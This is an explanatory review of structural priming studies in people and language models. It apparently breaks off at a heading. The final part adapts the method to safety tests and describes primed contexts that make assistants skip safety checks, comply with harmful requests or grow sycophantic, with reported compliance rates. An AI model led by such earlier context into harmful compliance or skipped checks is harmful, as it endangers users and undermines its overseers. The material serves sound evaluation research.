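# Structural Priming Methods for Measuring How Earlier Context Steers Language Model Behaviour

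## Structural priming and the context a chat model reads

Structural priming is the tendency to reuse or expect a sentence structure after meeting it, even when the words differ. For example, a speaker describing a picture of a boy, a girl and a dress is more likely to say "the boy showed the dress to the girl" after hearing "the woman gave the book to the man" than after hearing "the woman gave the man the book". Linguists call "gave the book to the man" a prepositional-object form because the preposition "to" introduces the recipient. "Gave the man the book" is a double-object form, in which two noun phrases follow the verb with no preposition. Both forms describe the same event, and English speakers switch between them mostly without noticing.

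Psychologists call the earlier sentence the prime and the later one the target. Since about 2019, researchers have also given primes and targets to language models, mainly to find out what grammar the models have learned. The same design might have a more practical use in measuring how earlier text affects a chat model's behaviour. A chat model reads a good deal of text before it answers each request, and that text can affect whether it refuses a harmful request or gives in to a user who insists on a falsehood. How well the method carries over depends partly on what it can measure in people, with whom psychologists have used it for forty years.

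### Bock's experiments

Kathryn Bock ran the first controlled study of structural priming in 1986. Pickering and Ferreira (2008), in *Structural Priming*, describe how she disguised it as a memory test. Speakers repeated a prime sentence aloud and then described an unrelated picture. One prime described a rock climber selling cocaine to an undercover agent, in either the prepositional-object or the double-object form. Another described a fan punching a referee, in either the active or the passive. Speakers tended to describe the picture in the form they had just repeated. Bock and Griffin (2000), in *The Persistence of Structural Priming*, report that the effects in the first of the 1986 experiments were 22 percentage points for datives (sentences with a recipient) and 8 for transitives (actives and passives).

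The two primes in a pair use the same verb and nouns and describe the same event, so speakers think about the same climber and the same sale whichever version they hear. If their later descriptions differ, the content of the prime cannot be the reason, and its structure is the main remaining explanation. In Bock and Griffin's procedure, each participant heard only one sentence from each pair. Across participants, every picture followed both versions equally often, so a picture that people tended to describe in the passive could not bias the comparison.

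A few other things change along with the structure, such as the word "to" and the rhythm of the sentence, and Bock and her colleagues tested these in turn. Primes with "for" ("baking a cake for her boss") raised the number of descriptions with "to" as much as primes with "to" did. "Susan brought a book to Stella" primed the prepositional form, while "Susan brought a book to study", which has much the same rhythm but a different structure, did not. In 1990 Bock and Helga Loebell also found that a sentence about a plane landing by a control tower primed passives as much as a real passive did, although the tower is a location and does not act on the plane. Pickering and Ferreira took results like these as compelling evidence that people store sentence structure separately from words and meaning.

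Bock and Loebell's interpretation of that last result has not held up. Ziegler, Bencini and colleagues (2019), in *How abstract is syntax?*, pointed out that all the 1990 location sentences contained "by" and a form of "be", as passives do. They reran the experiment online with 300 participants and added location sentences without those words, such as "The 747 has landed near the airport control tower". The "by" sentences primed passives as strongly as passives did, but the new sentences did not prime them. Rarity does not explain this failure, because the substitute prepositions were rarer than "by" on average, which should have made them stronger primes if anything.

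Ziegler and colleagues concluded that a shared abstract structure is not enough to prime a passive, and that shared words, event structure and rhythm might account for much of the other evidence too. Dell and Ferreira (2016) had written earlier, in *Thirty years of structural priming*, that there was no longer any doubt that priming can be independent of meaning. Both sides accept that primes change what people say, but they disagree about which property of the prime is responsible. Bock and Loebell had acknowledged the overlap in wording, yet Ziegler and colleagues found no study published in the almost thirty years since that had removed it. A pair of primes for a chat model may run to several paragraphs, which leaves far more room for unnoticed differences of this kind.

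### How large the effect is in people

Mahowald, James and colleagues (2016), in *A meta-analysis of syntactic priming in language production*, pooled the results of 73 papers that appeared between 1986 and 2013. Their unit is the log odds ratio. If speakers use a structure with probability p, its odds are p/(1−p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. The log odds ratio is the log-odds after one prime minus the log-odds after the other. In their worked example speakers use a passive 34% of the time after a passive prime and 20% of the time after an active one:

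log(0.34/0.66) − log(0.20/0.80) = 0.72

Undoing the logarithm gives an odds ratio of about 2.06, meaning that the passive prime roughly doubles the odds of a passive.

Where prime and target shared no important words, the average odds ratio across the literature was 1.67 (95% confidence interval 1.63 to 1.72). Where they did share words it was 3.26 (3.13 to 3.40). A structure that speakers would otherwise use 50% of the time therefore rises to about 63% or 77%. The same odds ratio produces quite different changes in percentage points from other starting rates, as simple arithmetic shows:

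| Rate without the prime | Rate at odds ratio 1.67 | Rate at odds ratio 3.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 16% | 27% |
| 50% | 63% | 77% |
| 90% | 94% | 97% |

An odds ratio of 1.67 could mean a change of thirteen percentage points or less than one, depending on the baseline rate. This matters for behaviour such as refusal, which in many settings is either very rare or nearly universal. The measure also becomes unreliable near these extremes. Mahowald and colleagues dropped 43 of their 386 experimental conditions because rates near 0 or 1 inflate the log odds ratio.

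In most of these experiments, "without the prime" means "after the opposite prime". Some studies also had a neutral baseline, with no prime or an irrelevant one, but the main meta-analysis ignored it. Bock and Griffin's second experiment used plain intransitive sentences as neutral primes. Speakers produced the structure of interest 55% of the time after a matching prime, 52% after a neutral one and 48% after the opposite one. So the difference between the two primes may be about twice the effect of either one alone. If the baseline is 50% and lies halfway between the two primed rates on the log-odds scale, an odds ratio of 1.67 between the primes means that the matching prime raises the rate to about 56% and the opposite prime lowers it to about 44%.

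The basic effect is well established. Mahowald and colleagues estimated that studies testing only whether priming occurs had an 82% chance of detecting an effect of the size that exists (their statistical power), and they found no sign of major p-hacking (rerunning analyses until one comes out significant). The size of the effect is a little less certain than the narrow intervals suggest. A regression across all the papers gave an odds ratio of 1.68 without shared words, but 1.46 when limited to papers whose authors had supplied raw data. Studies of what makes priming stronger or weaker had average power of only 53%, so they would miss a real difference nearly half the time. Many of the finer claims about priming rest on such studies.

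Children seem to show a larger effect than adults. *A meta-analysis of syntactic priming experiments in children* (2024) covers 37 studies with 2,378 participants and reports a log odds ratio of 1.44, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 81%. The most comparable adult figure is Mahowald and colleagues' overall estimate of 0.87, which combines results with and without shared words and is equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 70%. The child and adult literatures mix designs in different proportions, so age may not explain the whole gap. The child studies of moderating factors were also typically underpowered.

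### Shared words, rarity, dose and lag

Priming is stronger when the prime and target share a verb or another content word. Psychologists call this the lexical boost, and in the adult meta-analysis it was larger than the basic priming effect. When other material came between prime and target, the boost essentially vanished, while the basic effect shrank only slightly.

Rarer or more surprising primes have larger effects, a pattern known as the inverse frequency effect. English speakers prefer the active voice, and *Stronger Syntactic Alignment in the Presence of an Interlocutor* reports that speakers used more passives after a passive prime than after a baseline prime, but did not use more actives after an active prime. In Dutch, the double-object form is the less common dative, and *Structural Priming and Inverse Preference Effects in L2 Grammaticality Judgment and Production* cites work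 in which it was the stronger prime.

Dose is the number of primes a person meets, and the effects of primes add up. Experiments that present a block of primes before the targets find larger effects than experiments with single primes, although blocks differ from single trials in other ways. Dell and Ferreira cite cumulative effects that lasted at least a week.

Lag is the amount of material between prime and target. Bock and Griffin separated them with 0, 4 or 10 unrelated sentences, and the longest gap lasted about 72 seconds. Priming was reliable at lags 0 and 10 but absent at lag 4, chiefly because of the active and passive items. The dative items alone gave differences of 12, 7 and 10 points at the three lags. Later authors usually summarise the outcome as priming that was undiminished after ten sentences, but Bock and Griffin found only that there was no consistent decline, which is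 weaker than showing that priming stayed constant.

There are two competing explanations for these effects. According to the residual activation account, a structure stays partly activated after use, so the speaker is more likely to choose it again until the activation fades. The activation should fade quickly. In one influential model of speech production, 87% of it is gone after one second and all of it after two, which is hard to reconcile with priming that lasts more than a minute. According to the implicit learning account, each sentence slightly adjusts the processes that build sentences, without the speaker's awareness. That would explain why priming lasts, and why it still occurs in people with amnesia, who cannot form conscious memories of the prime. If people learn most when a sentence violates their expectations, this account also explains the inverse frequency effect.

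The lexical boost fits the learning account less well because it disappears so quickly. Several researchers therefore attribute the boost to explicit memory of the prime's wording, and the rest of the priming effect to implicit learning. Researchers have since tested learning accounts on language models, whose weights usually stay fixed during a conversation.

### Semantic and social priming

Two other lines of research use the word "priming", and their results should not be assumed to apply to structural priming. In semantic priming, people recognise a word more quickly after reading one with a related meaning, such as "nurse" after "doctor". The effect usually fades fast, and Bock and Griffin cite losses of between 30% and almost 100% after a single intervening word. In a chat, an earlier passage about weapons might change an answer about weapons because the subject is the same. A matched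 pair of primes keeps the subject constant to rule out this explanation.

Social priming is the claim that incidental words or images change how people behave. In the best-known study, from 1996, John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences that contained words associated with old age. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the study in 2012 with automatic timing and found no slowing. In a second experiment, participants did walk more slowly, but only when the experimenters expected them to. Several other prominent social priming results have also failed to replicate.

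Structural priming has a much better record, though it does not extend to every domain. Earlier work reported that the grouping of terms in an arithmetic expression primes the grouping of phrases in a sentence. *A lack of robust cross-domain structural priming effects* describes two attempts to reproduce this, one online and one in person. The combined data from the 273 participants favoured no effect. Sentence structure is arguably further from refusals than arithmetic is from sentences, and successful priming with datives is no evidence that sentence structure will prime refusals.

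### What a chat model reads before it answers

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

For every reply, the chat software assembles the conversation into one such sequence and passes it to the model. The sequence normally begins with a system prompt, which sets out the developer's rules and the model's role and is often hidden from the user. The user's turns follow, interleaved with the model's earlier replies. If the model can search the web, open files or run programs, the results are included too, so part of the context may come from people outside the conversation. A developer or user may also add demonstrations,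 which are example requests paired with answers that show the model what kind of reply to give. Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer, and that text sits between the earlier context and the answer.

Special markers separate these parts, and training teaches the model to treat them differently, for instance to give a system prompt more authority than a web page. They still form one sequence, and any part can change the probability of the next token, so an experimenter can use any part as a prime. That includes the model's own turns, because many developer interfaces accept a conversation history containing replies the model never gave. The experimenter can also present the same target after two different primes in separate runs, with nothing carried over between them, which Bock could not do with a person.

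Log-odds suit these models well because of how they compute probabilities. The model gives each candidate token *i* a score *z*, and its probability is exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*) over the whole vocabulary. For two candidates *a* and *b* the sum cancels:

log(*p<sub>a</sub>*/*p<sub>b</sub>*) = *z<sub>a</sub>* − *z<sub>b</sub>*

Suppose the text so far is "The boy showed the". If the next word is "dress", the sentence will probably take the prepositional-object form, and if it is "girl", the double-object form. Say the model gives "dress" a probability of 0.30 and "girl" 0.10 after one prime, and 0.20 and 0.10 after the other. The odds of "dress" against "girl" are then 3 and 2, so the odds ratio is 1.5. The comparison leaves out all other words, much as psychologists discard picture descriptions that fit neither structure. Refusals are harder to measure because a model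 can phrase one in many ways and no single token identifies it, so researchers usually sample whole replies and count the refusals.

The kind of model under test also matters. A base model has learned only to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Given a transcript in which one party answers every question rudely, it will tend to continue rudely, because the transcript would probably continue that way. Developers turn a base model into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its replies, which teaches it to follow requests and to refuse some of them. Chat products run on instruction-tuned models. An experimenter who wants to change how often such a model refuses has to overcome its default behaviour. On many harmful requests, it refuses close to 100% of the time without any prime, and Mahowald and colleagues stopped trusting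 the log odds ratio at such rates.

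## How priming is measured in language models

An experimenter can compute the probability a language model gives to any sentence, whereas a psychologist has to wait for a speaker to say something. Most of the early work on priming in language models used these probabilities. Later studies had the models generate text and counted the structures they produced, which is closer to what Bock did with people. Both methods detect priming, but their results can differ on which structures it affects most.

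### Two primes and one target

Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, defined a measure that several later studies adopted. The experimenter takes a target sentence with structure X and two matched primes, one with structure X and one with the alternative structure Y. The priming effect is

log P(target X | prime X) − log P(target X | prime Y)

where the vertical bar means "given that this text came before". To get each term, the experimenter puts the prime and a full stop in front of the target and adds up the log probabilities of the target's tokens. The effect is positive if the target is more probable after the prime that shares its structure.

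Take the target "The guest threw the pot to the lady". One prime is "A teacher cooked a chicken for a worker" and the other is "A teacher cooked a worker a chicken". Suppose that "pot" has a probability of 0.002 after the prepositional prime and 0.001 after the double-object prime, that "to" has 0.30 and 0.20, and that every other word has the same probability in both cases. The other words then cancel:

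log(0.002/0.001) + log(0.30/0.20) = 0.69 + 0.41 = 1.10

Undoing the logarithm gives 3, so the sentence is three times as probable after the prime that shares its structure. The sentence is still very improbable. The sentences Sinclair and colleagues used had an average probability of around 10<sup>−18</sup>.

In 2019, Grusha Prasad, Marten van Schijndel and Tal Linzen used a different method, which Sinclair and colleagues describe. They fine-tuned a model on sentences with one structure, so the primes changed its weights. Then they compared how far perplexity fell for two target sentences, one with that structure and one without. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and it can fall further for a sentence that the model predicted badly to begin with. If one target's perplexity falls from 200 to 160 and the other's from 50 to 40, both have fallen by a fifth, but the first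 drop is four times as large in absolute terms.

Prasad and colleagues used a regression to remove the influence of starting perplexity. This works if the relationship is linear with even scatter, but Sinclair and colleagues found that neither condition held in their data. Subtracting the scores for the same target after two different primes avoids the problem, because the target's difficulty is the same in both scores.

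A single priming effect can still be misleading if one of the primes makes every later sentence more probable, regardless of structure. Sinclair and colleagues therefore tested both structures as targets. They counted positive effects for both as clear evidence of priming. If one effect was positive and the other negative, they counted this as a bias towards one of the primes. When the two targets are versions of the same sentence, adding their priming effects removes the bias, because a general boost raises one effect and lowers the other by the same amount. The sum is also the log odds ratio for choosing one version over the other.

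That sum is the closest match to the figures psychologists report. Sinclair and colleagues argue that even a single effect is directly comparable with Mahowald and colleagues' results, because log probability and log-odds are almost equal when probabilities are tiny. The arithmetic is right, but it gives the odds of one exact sentence against everything else the model could produce, rather than the odds of one structure against its alternative.

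### The Prime-LM corpus

To use the measure on a large scale, Sinclair and colleagues built Prime-LM, a corpus of about 1.3 million prime and target pairs. They filled sentence templates with common English words, including 119 nouns, 48 transitive verbs and 16 verbs that take a recipient. In nearly all of the corpus, each target appears with ten different primes and the priming effect is their average, which limits the influence of any one unusual prime.

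The core part of the corpus keeps similarities between prime and target to a minimum. They share no nouns or verbs, and a database of human word associations shows no link between their words. If the prime uses "a", the target uses "the", and if a prepositional prime uses "for", the target uses "to". A typical prime is "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney", followed by the target "The professor sent the tea to the band".

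In passives, the effect of structure is harder to separate from the effect of repeated words. Sinclair and colleagues alternated "is" and "was", but they could not remove "by", which leaves the kind of word overlap that Ziegler and colleagues warned about in studies of people. The dative results are therefore better evidence for priming by structure alone.

Sinclair and colleagues tested eleven models from the GPT-2, DialoGPT and GPT-Neo families. These models date from 2019 to 2021 and are much smaller than current ones, so the results are now of historical interest, although researchers still use the corpus. GPT2-large gave the target a higher probability after the matching prime for 60.5% of actives, 81.0% of passives, 65.4% of prepositional objects and 72.1% of double objects. Without priming or bias, each figure would be about 50%.

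Only GPT2-large and GPT2-XL showed positive priming effects for all four structures. In DialoGPT-small, passive primes raised the probability of active targets more than active primes did, so testing only passive targets would have made its priming look strong. Two older networks trained on shuffled sentences showed no notable effect, as expected if models learn priming from similarities between neighbouring sentences in ordinary text.

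### What changes the effect

With GPT2-large, Sinclair and colleagues then changed one feature of the core corpus at a time.

Repeating words from the prime in the target made priming much stronger, and repeating the verb helped more than repeating nouns. For actives and double objects, the largest boost came from repeating only the function words, such as "the" and "to". People seem to differ in this, judging by Bock's primes with "for". As an upper limit, Sinclair and colleagues used the target itself as the prime, which gave effects of 2.5 for actives, 7.2 for passives, 9.2 for prepositional objects and 10.1 for double objects. No other condition reached these values.

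**Meaning.** Related words, such as "struck" in the prime and "beaten" in the target, also strengthened priming, though less so for prepositional objects. Nonsensical primes, such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate", weakened it. With these primes, the effect stayed positive for passives and double objects but turned negative for actives and prepositional objects. In people, nonsensical sentences prime about as well as sensible ones. GPT2-large therefore responded to both structure and meaning, even in sentences designed to isolate structure.

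**Distance.** The prime took one of four positions before the target, and short fillers such as "you might come" took the other three. Priming was strongest when the prime was next to the target. At the greatest distance, it had dropped drastically for datives but was still fairly strong for actives and passives.

**Repetition.** For all four structures, the priming effect grew at every step as the number of primes rose from one to five. However, Sinclair and colleagues always compared these primes with a single prime of the opposite structure. Some of the growth could come from the extra text, because five simple sentences may make a sixth more probable whatever their structure. Comparing five primes with five opposite primes would rule this out. The distance test also used a single opposite prime for comparison, but the context before the target was always four sentences long, so extra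 text cannot explain the decline with distance.

They also lengthened some noun phrases, as in "the awful tea from Spain", so that the prime and target no longer had the same sequence of parts of speech. Priming fell in several of these conditions but stayed positive in all. GPT2-large was probably responding to something more abstract than word order, though part of the main result may depend on how uniform the sentences are.

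### Where in the sentence priming appears

Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, ran the dative half of Prime-LM on eight models. One was GPT2-large, and the others were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023: Llama 2, Falcon, Mistral and their instruction-tuned versions. All eight leaned towards double objects, GPT2-large the least. Only 26% to 38% of the core items showed priming in both directions. In people, priming is usually positive for both structures and stronger for the prepositional one.

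Part of this imbalance came from the way priming was measured. The priming effect is a sum over tokens, so each word contributes to it. "The girl gave the ball to the boy" and "The girl gave the boy the ball" begin with the same four words. If the double-object prime makes "gave" more probable, the increase is the same in both targets, which adds to the double-object effect and subtracts from the prepositional one. The shared words accounted for roughly half of the total score, although they can't be used to tell whether the prime and target structures match.

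Jumelet and colleagues therefore started measuring at the fifth word, where the sentences diverge. In the chat version of Llama 2, the correlation between the two effects weakened from −0.76 to −0.52, so priming still tended to favour one structure over the other, but less than the original measure suggested. Priming was most consistent and balanced one word later, at "to" in the prepositional sentence and at the last "the" in the double-object one. People already show priming at the preceding noun.

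Repeating a noun made only that noun more likely. Repeating a verb also made the words after it more likely to refer to a person in double-object sentences and to a thing in prepositional ones.

Jumelet and colleagues then fitted a regression to 30,000 items to find what predicts the size of the effect. Repeated words mattered most. The coefficient for a repeated verb was about 1.5 for both structures. For repeated determiners ("a" or "the"), it was 1.0 for prepositional objects and 1.7 for double objects, and for repeated prepositions it was 1.0 and 0.2 respectively. More surprising primes had larger effects, with coefficients of about 0.4, which matches the inverse frequency effect in people. Priming was also stronger when the prime's verb appeared in its less common structure. Most of the verbs favoured the prepositional form, which may explain part of the lean towards double objects.

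Together, these predictors explained only about a quarter of the variation. The software also reported that neither regression had converged, meaning the fitting procedure had not settled on a final answer. The large gap between repeated words and the other predictors is probably real, but the exact coefficients are less certain.

### From probabilities to generated text

Measuring a target's probability gives a precise number for every item without anyone having to label sentence structures. But a target can become three times as probable and still never appear in the model's output. Counting structures in generated text measures what a user would see. This requires many samples and a reliable way to label them, but it is often the only option for commercial models whose developers do not release full probabilities.

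Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, used this approach with early-2023 versions of ChatGPT and the open 13-billion-parameter model Vicuna. They adapted an experiment by Martin Pickering and Holly Branigan in which people completed unfinished sentences. "The racing driver gave the torn overall …" favours a prepositional ending, and "The racing driver gave the helpful mechanic …" favours a double object. The model completed one of these and then a neutral target such as "The patient showed …". They ran each of the 32 pairs 1,000 times.

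ChatGPT completed the target with a prepositional object 71% of the time after a prepositional prime and 58% after a double-object prime, an odds ratio of about 1.8. For Vicuna, the rates were 81% and 51%, an odds ratio of about 4.1. Both models showed a lexical boost, meaning that priming was stronger when the prime and target had the same verb. The shift was 15 percentage points with the same verb and 10 with different verbs for ChatGPT, and 38 and 21 for Vicuna.

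A difference in procedure weakens the comparison between the two models. Cai and colleagues gave Vicuna one pair per conversation but gave ChatGPT many pairs in the same conversation, where earlier sentences could have made the effect of each prime harder to isolate. They also classified each prime by the structure the model produced, and dropped the pairs that fitted neither structure, which were 23% of pairs for ChatGPT and 20% for Vicuna. If a model happened to be more likely to produce prepositional endings in a particular conversation, they would tend to appear in both prime and target, which could account for some of the measured priming. Experimenters can avoid this problem by writing the whole prime themselves.

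In *Patterns of Priming in Production* (September 2026), Pucci, Li and Sinclair gave models an unfinished sentence such as "The student sent the …" and kept the first sentence that resulted. The main comparison used four contexts: no earlier text, a sentence without a dative, a dative with the opposite structure, and a dative with the matching structure. None of the context sentences, or primes, was related in meaning to the unfinished sentence. In a further condition, the unfinished sentence began with a person from the prime, so a prime about giving a toy to a man was followed by "The man sent the …".

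The study tested seven small base models from 2023 to 2025, with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters: Phi-2 and two sizes each of Gemma 2, EuroLLM and Qwen3. The table gives simple averages of the seven models' rates.

| Context before the unfinished sentence | Prepositional completions | Double-object completions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Sentence without a dative | 8.7% | 2.6% |
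| Dative with the opposite structure | 19.9% | 4.3% |
| Dative with the matching structure | 27.3% | 9.0% |
| Matching structure, same person continues | 33.3% | 21.2% |

Every model produced both structures significantly more often after an unrelated matching prime than after each of the first three contexts. The size of the effect depends heavily on the baseline. A matching prime raised prepositional completions by 18 points over no context, but a dative prime with the opposite structure also raised them by 11 points. Any sentence about giving or sending seems to make another one more likely. Only the remaining 7 points depend on the prime's structure, and without the opposite prime for comparison, researchers would have attributed all 18 to it.

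Pucci and colleagues labelled the completions with a classifier they built on BERT, an older language model often used to classify text. They checked it on three models, and it agreed with human labels 90% of the time for Gemma-2-2B, 89% for Phi-2 and 86% for EuroLLM-1.7B. High overall accuracy is easier to reach here because most completions contain no dative. The classifier missed 35% to 42% of the double objects, and only half of the EuroLLM-1.7B sentences it labelled prepositional were correctly labelled. The percentages in the table are therefore approximate. The classifier labelled the completed sentences without their primes, so its errors are more likely to have hidden some of the priming than to have created it.

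Pucci and colleagues also repeated the baseline comparisons on hand-labelled completions from the same three models. Ten of the twelve differences from the no-context and non-dative baselines were in the expected direction, but only one was statistically significant. The sample of 100 completions per condition was too small to detect most effects of this size.

### Why absolute and relative increases disagree

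Pucci and colleagues found a larger priming effect in percentage points for prepositional objects than for double objects. The average rate of prepositional objects was 7.4 points higher after a matching prime than after the opposite one, compared with 4.7 points for double objects. In relative terms, the effect was larger for double objects, whose rate more than doubled, while the rate of prepositional objects rose by a little over a third.

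Double objects gained fewer percentage points than prepositional objects, but their relative increase was larger because they started from a much lower rate. Odds ratios partly adjust for this difference, and the averages in the table give ratios of about 1.5 for prepositional objects and 2.2 for double objects. With an odds ratio of 1.5, double objects would have risen to only about 6% instead of 9%. The rarer structure therefore seems to prime more strongly, as the probability studies found, and prepositional objects gained more points mostly because they were already more common.

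These odds compare each structure with all other completions, and about 70% of completions after a dative prime contained no dative at all. If these are discarded, as psychologists do, there are 6.4 prepositional completions for every double-object completion after a prepositional prime, and 2.2 after a double-object prime. Dividing 6.4 by 2.2 gives an odds ratio of about 2.9. The ratio is the same for both structures because only these two structures are now being compared. Across the seven models it ranges from about 2.2 to 4.0, and it is higher for the larger model in all three families that have two sizes.

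Mahowald and colleagues' average odds ratio for people was 1.67 without shared words. The materials and tasks differ too much to conclude that models are more susceptible than people, but structural priming clearly has more than a marginal effect on generated text. One set of completions produced odds ratios of 1.5, 2.2 and 2.9 depending on how the odds were calculated, so a priming result means little unless the calculation is reported with it.

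The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Continuing with the same person raised double-object completions from 9.0% to 21.2%, which Pucci and colleagues take as a sign that coherence strengthens priming. But continuing with the same person also repeats a word from the prime, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully separate coherence from a lexical boost. Their comparison also kept the prime's structure fixed and changed only the unfinished sentence. If sentences that begin with the same person are completed as datives more often after any prime, the double-object rate would rise without any increase in priming.

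### Contexts full of ungrammatical sentences

In all of these experiments, both structures are correct English. Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2023), in *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, asked whether context can also make a model favour an ungrammatical sentence. They started from standard grammar tests with pairs such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50% on simple pairs.

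They then placed the same context, up to about 1,000 tokens long, in front of both sentences. Some contexts came from the same grammar test as the target and others from different tests. Each contained either only correct sentences or only incorrect ones. As a control, they used unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. The models were GPT-2 and five versions of OPT with up to 6.7 billion parameters, all base models from 2022 or earlier.

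| Context | Change in accuracy on BLiMP, the largest test set |
|---|---|
| Correct sentences, same test | up by 15 points or more |
| Correct sentences, different tests | up by 5 points at most |
| Incorrect sentences, same test | down by 50 to 80 points |
| Incorrect sentences, different tests | down by 20 points at most |
| Wikipedia sentences | no significant effect of length |

After enough ungrammatical sentences of the matching kind, the models scored far below the 50% expected from random guessing, consistently favouring the ungrammatical version. They could evidently still tell the sentences apart, but the context had reversed their preference. Accuracy fell further as the context became longer, and the largest OPT model had the biggest drop.

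These changes are much larger than those from single primes, but the contexts also contain many more primes, since 1,000 tokens can hold dozens of short sentences that all break the same rule. The Wikipedia control shows that context length alone did not cause the changes. To test whether the models were simply copying a template, Sinha and colleagues added opening phrases and extra clauses to the context sentences, or put the sentences inside quotations. The effect shrank only slightly. They also found no clear relationship between the effect and the number of words that the context and target shared.

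They repeated part of the experiment with CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence expresses a social stereotype more strongly than the other. They counted the less stereotyped sentence as correct, and the contexts contained sentences about the same kind of bias as the pair, such as race or age, or different kinds. The results were largely similar to those for grammar, so the effect of matching context is not limited to grammar.

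## Adapting the priming design to safety-relevant behaviour

To use the priming design on safety, an experimenter replaces the target sentence with a request or a decision, and the two sentence structures with two kinds of earlier conduct. Most of the controls from grammar experiments still work. But it is harder to say what the earlier and later behaviour have in common, because a refusal and a harmful answer differ in much more than form.

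### Building the experiment

In an invented example, a developer wants to know whether an AI assistant is more likely to skip a safety check if it has skipped a different one earlier in the conversation. In one target, a user asks the assistant to restart a conveyor belt before an inspector has signed it off, and the safe answer is to wait for the sign-off.

The experiment needs many such targets, and the model should sometimes refuse them and sometimes agree, since a prime can do little to change a response that the model always gives. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, ran a pilot on every candidate request and kept only those in this middle range. Because of this selection, the results describe borderline requests and may not hold for ones that a model refuses firmly.

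The two matched primes share the same user turn, in which a library member asks the assistant to release an old map before the librarian has confirmed the loan. In prime A the assistant replies, "I have released the map without the confirmation." In prime B it replies, "I have held the map for the confirmation." The replies have the same length, layout and tone.

Primes can sometimes be matched more closely. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) put a question such as "Is chess a sport?" into a conversation, wrote the model's reply as either "Yes" or "No" so that the two conversations differed in exactly one token, and then measured its answer to a different question about chess. Longer primes can rarely be matched this closely, and small accidental differences can have large effects. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), a base model gave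 harmful responses to 42.4% of unsafe requests when its reply began with one opening, and to 0.2% when it began with another that differed only in punctuation and spacing.

The library setting keeps the prime and the target on separate topics, with as few shared words as possible. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) uses a single topic instead. In one of its 100 scenarios, the history describes someone buying leaked exam material, and the model then chooses whether to keep using it. This is realistic for AI agents, which often read a log of earlier actions on the same job. But a model that makes the unsafe choice may be continuing a story, and the result does not show that unsafe conduct in one setting affects conduct in another.

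A neutral baseline, which here could be a library exchange with no confirmation outstanding, shows which of the two primes causes a difference. Comparing it with a second baseline that has no earlier exchange shows the effect of adding any text. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) uses both kinds. The experimenters planted a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable" in the model's earlier reply to a moral question. They then added one of 13 lines of pressure, an irrelevant line about looking at the question again that evening, or no line. Baselines also show whether an effect is stronger in one direction. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) pairs each influence with one that pushes the opposite way, and reports that some influences are stronger in one direction and some backfire.

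The experimenter can vary the dose without lengthening the context by fixing the number of earlier exchanges, for example at eight, and changing how many of them are primes. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, kept the total number of demonstrations constant while changing the share that showed harmful compliance. To vary the lag, the experimenter keeps a single prime among the eight exchanges and moves it further from the target. Dose and lag should vary separately, because in a block of eight primes the first is seven exchanges further from the target than the last.

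Each target is paired with every prime, and each pairing gets a fresh conversation. If a conversation contains several primes, their order should be random. The order of any answer options should also be random, because models can favour the first option.

### Scoring the answer

If the target has fixed options, such as "restart" and "wait", the experimenter can compute log-odds from the model's next-token probabilities. Armstrong summed the probabilities of every token that could begin "Yes", with or without a capital letter or leading space, did the same for "No", and took the log of the ratio. Armstrong also averaged over two system prompts that listed the answer words in opposite orders.

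The options must include a safe one. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) describes multiple-choice questions in which all four options are harmful, and tests the effect of adding a fifth, "I refuse to answer." Without a safe option, the score would not show whether the model chose a harmful answer because it was willing to help or because it had no acceptable choice.

With reasoning models, the probability of an answer can change once the model has reasoned. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) shows one way to measure it before and after reasoning. In one condition, the model must answer YES or NO at once. In the other, it first writes two to four sentences of reasoning, and the experimenters then add the same cue and compute the score in the same way. A prime could change the first score but not the second if the model corrects for it while reasoning, so a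 study should report which score it used.

If the experimenter samples whole replies instead, a judge has to label them. Newer models often hedge, so Meincke and colleagues used three labels: refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. The judge should see the target and the reply but not the prime, so that it cannot guess the condition. The comparison is still informative if the judge makes mistakes equally often after both primes.

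### What takes the place of structure

In grammatical priming, the prime and target share a sentence structure. For behaviour, the shared property could be any of at least three things, and each predicts a different pattern of results.

The assistant may have picked up a response pattern from the context, such as complying or refusing. If it has learned only to grant requests, then a harmless exchange in which it renews a library card should make it more likely to restart the belt. It may instead have picked up a decision rule, such as "skip a check if someone is waiting". In that case the library card exchange should have no effect, but the one with the unconfirmed map should, and the effect should extend to other kinds of checks. Finally, the assistant may have picked up a character. If the prime evokes a careless assistant, it should also change behaviour unrelated to checks, such as how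 the assistant handles private information.

Dai and Patel tested the idea of a general response pattern by comparing helpful answers to harmful requests with helpful answers to benign ones. If only compliance mattered, the two kinds of demonstration would be interchangeable, and only their total number would count. They rejected this hypothesis for all four models they tested. Either a rule about harmful requests or a compliant character could still explain the results, and separating the two would require targets for which they predict different responses.

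An experimenter has to choose the candidate before writing the primes, because that choice determines what must stay the same between them. If the candidate is a decision rule, both primes should portray equally polite and competent assistants, or a difference in character could produce the result.

### The objection from meaning

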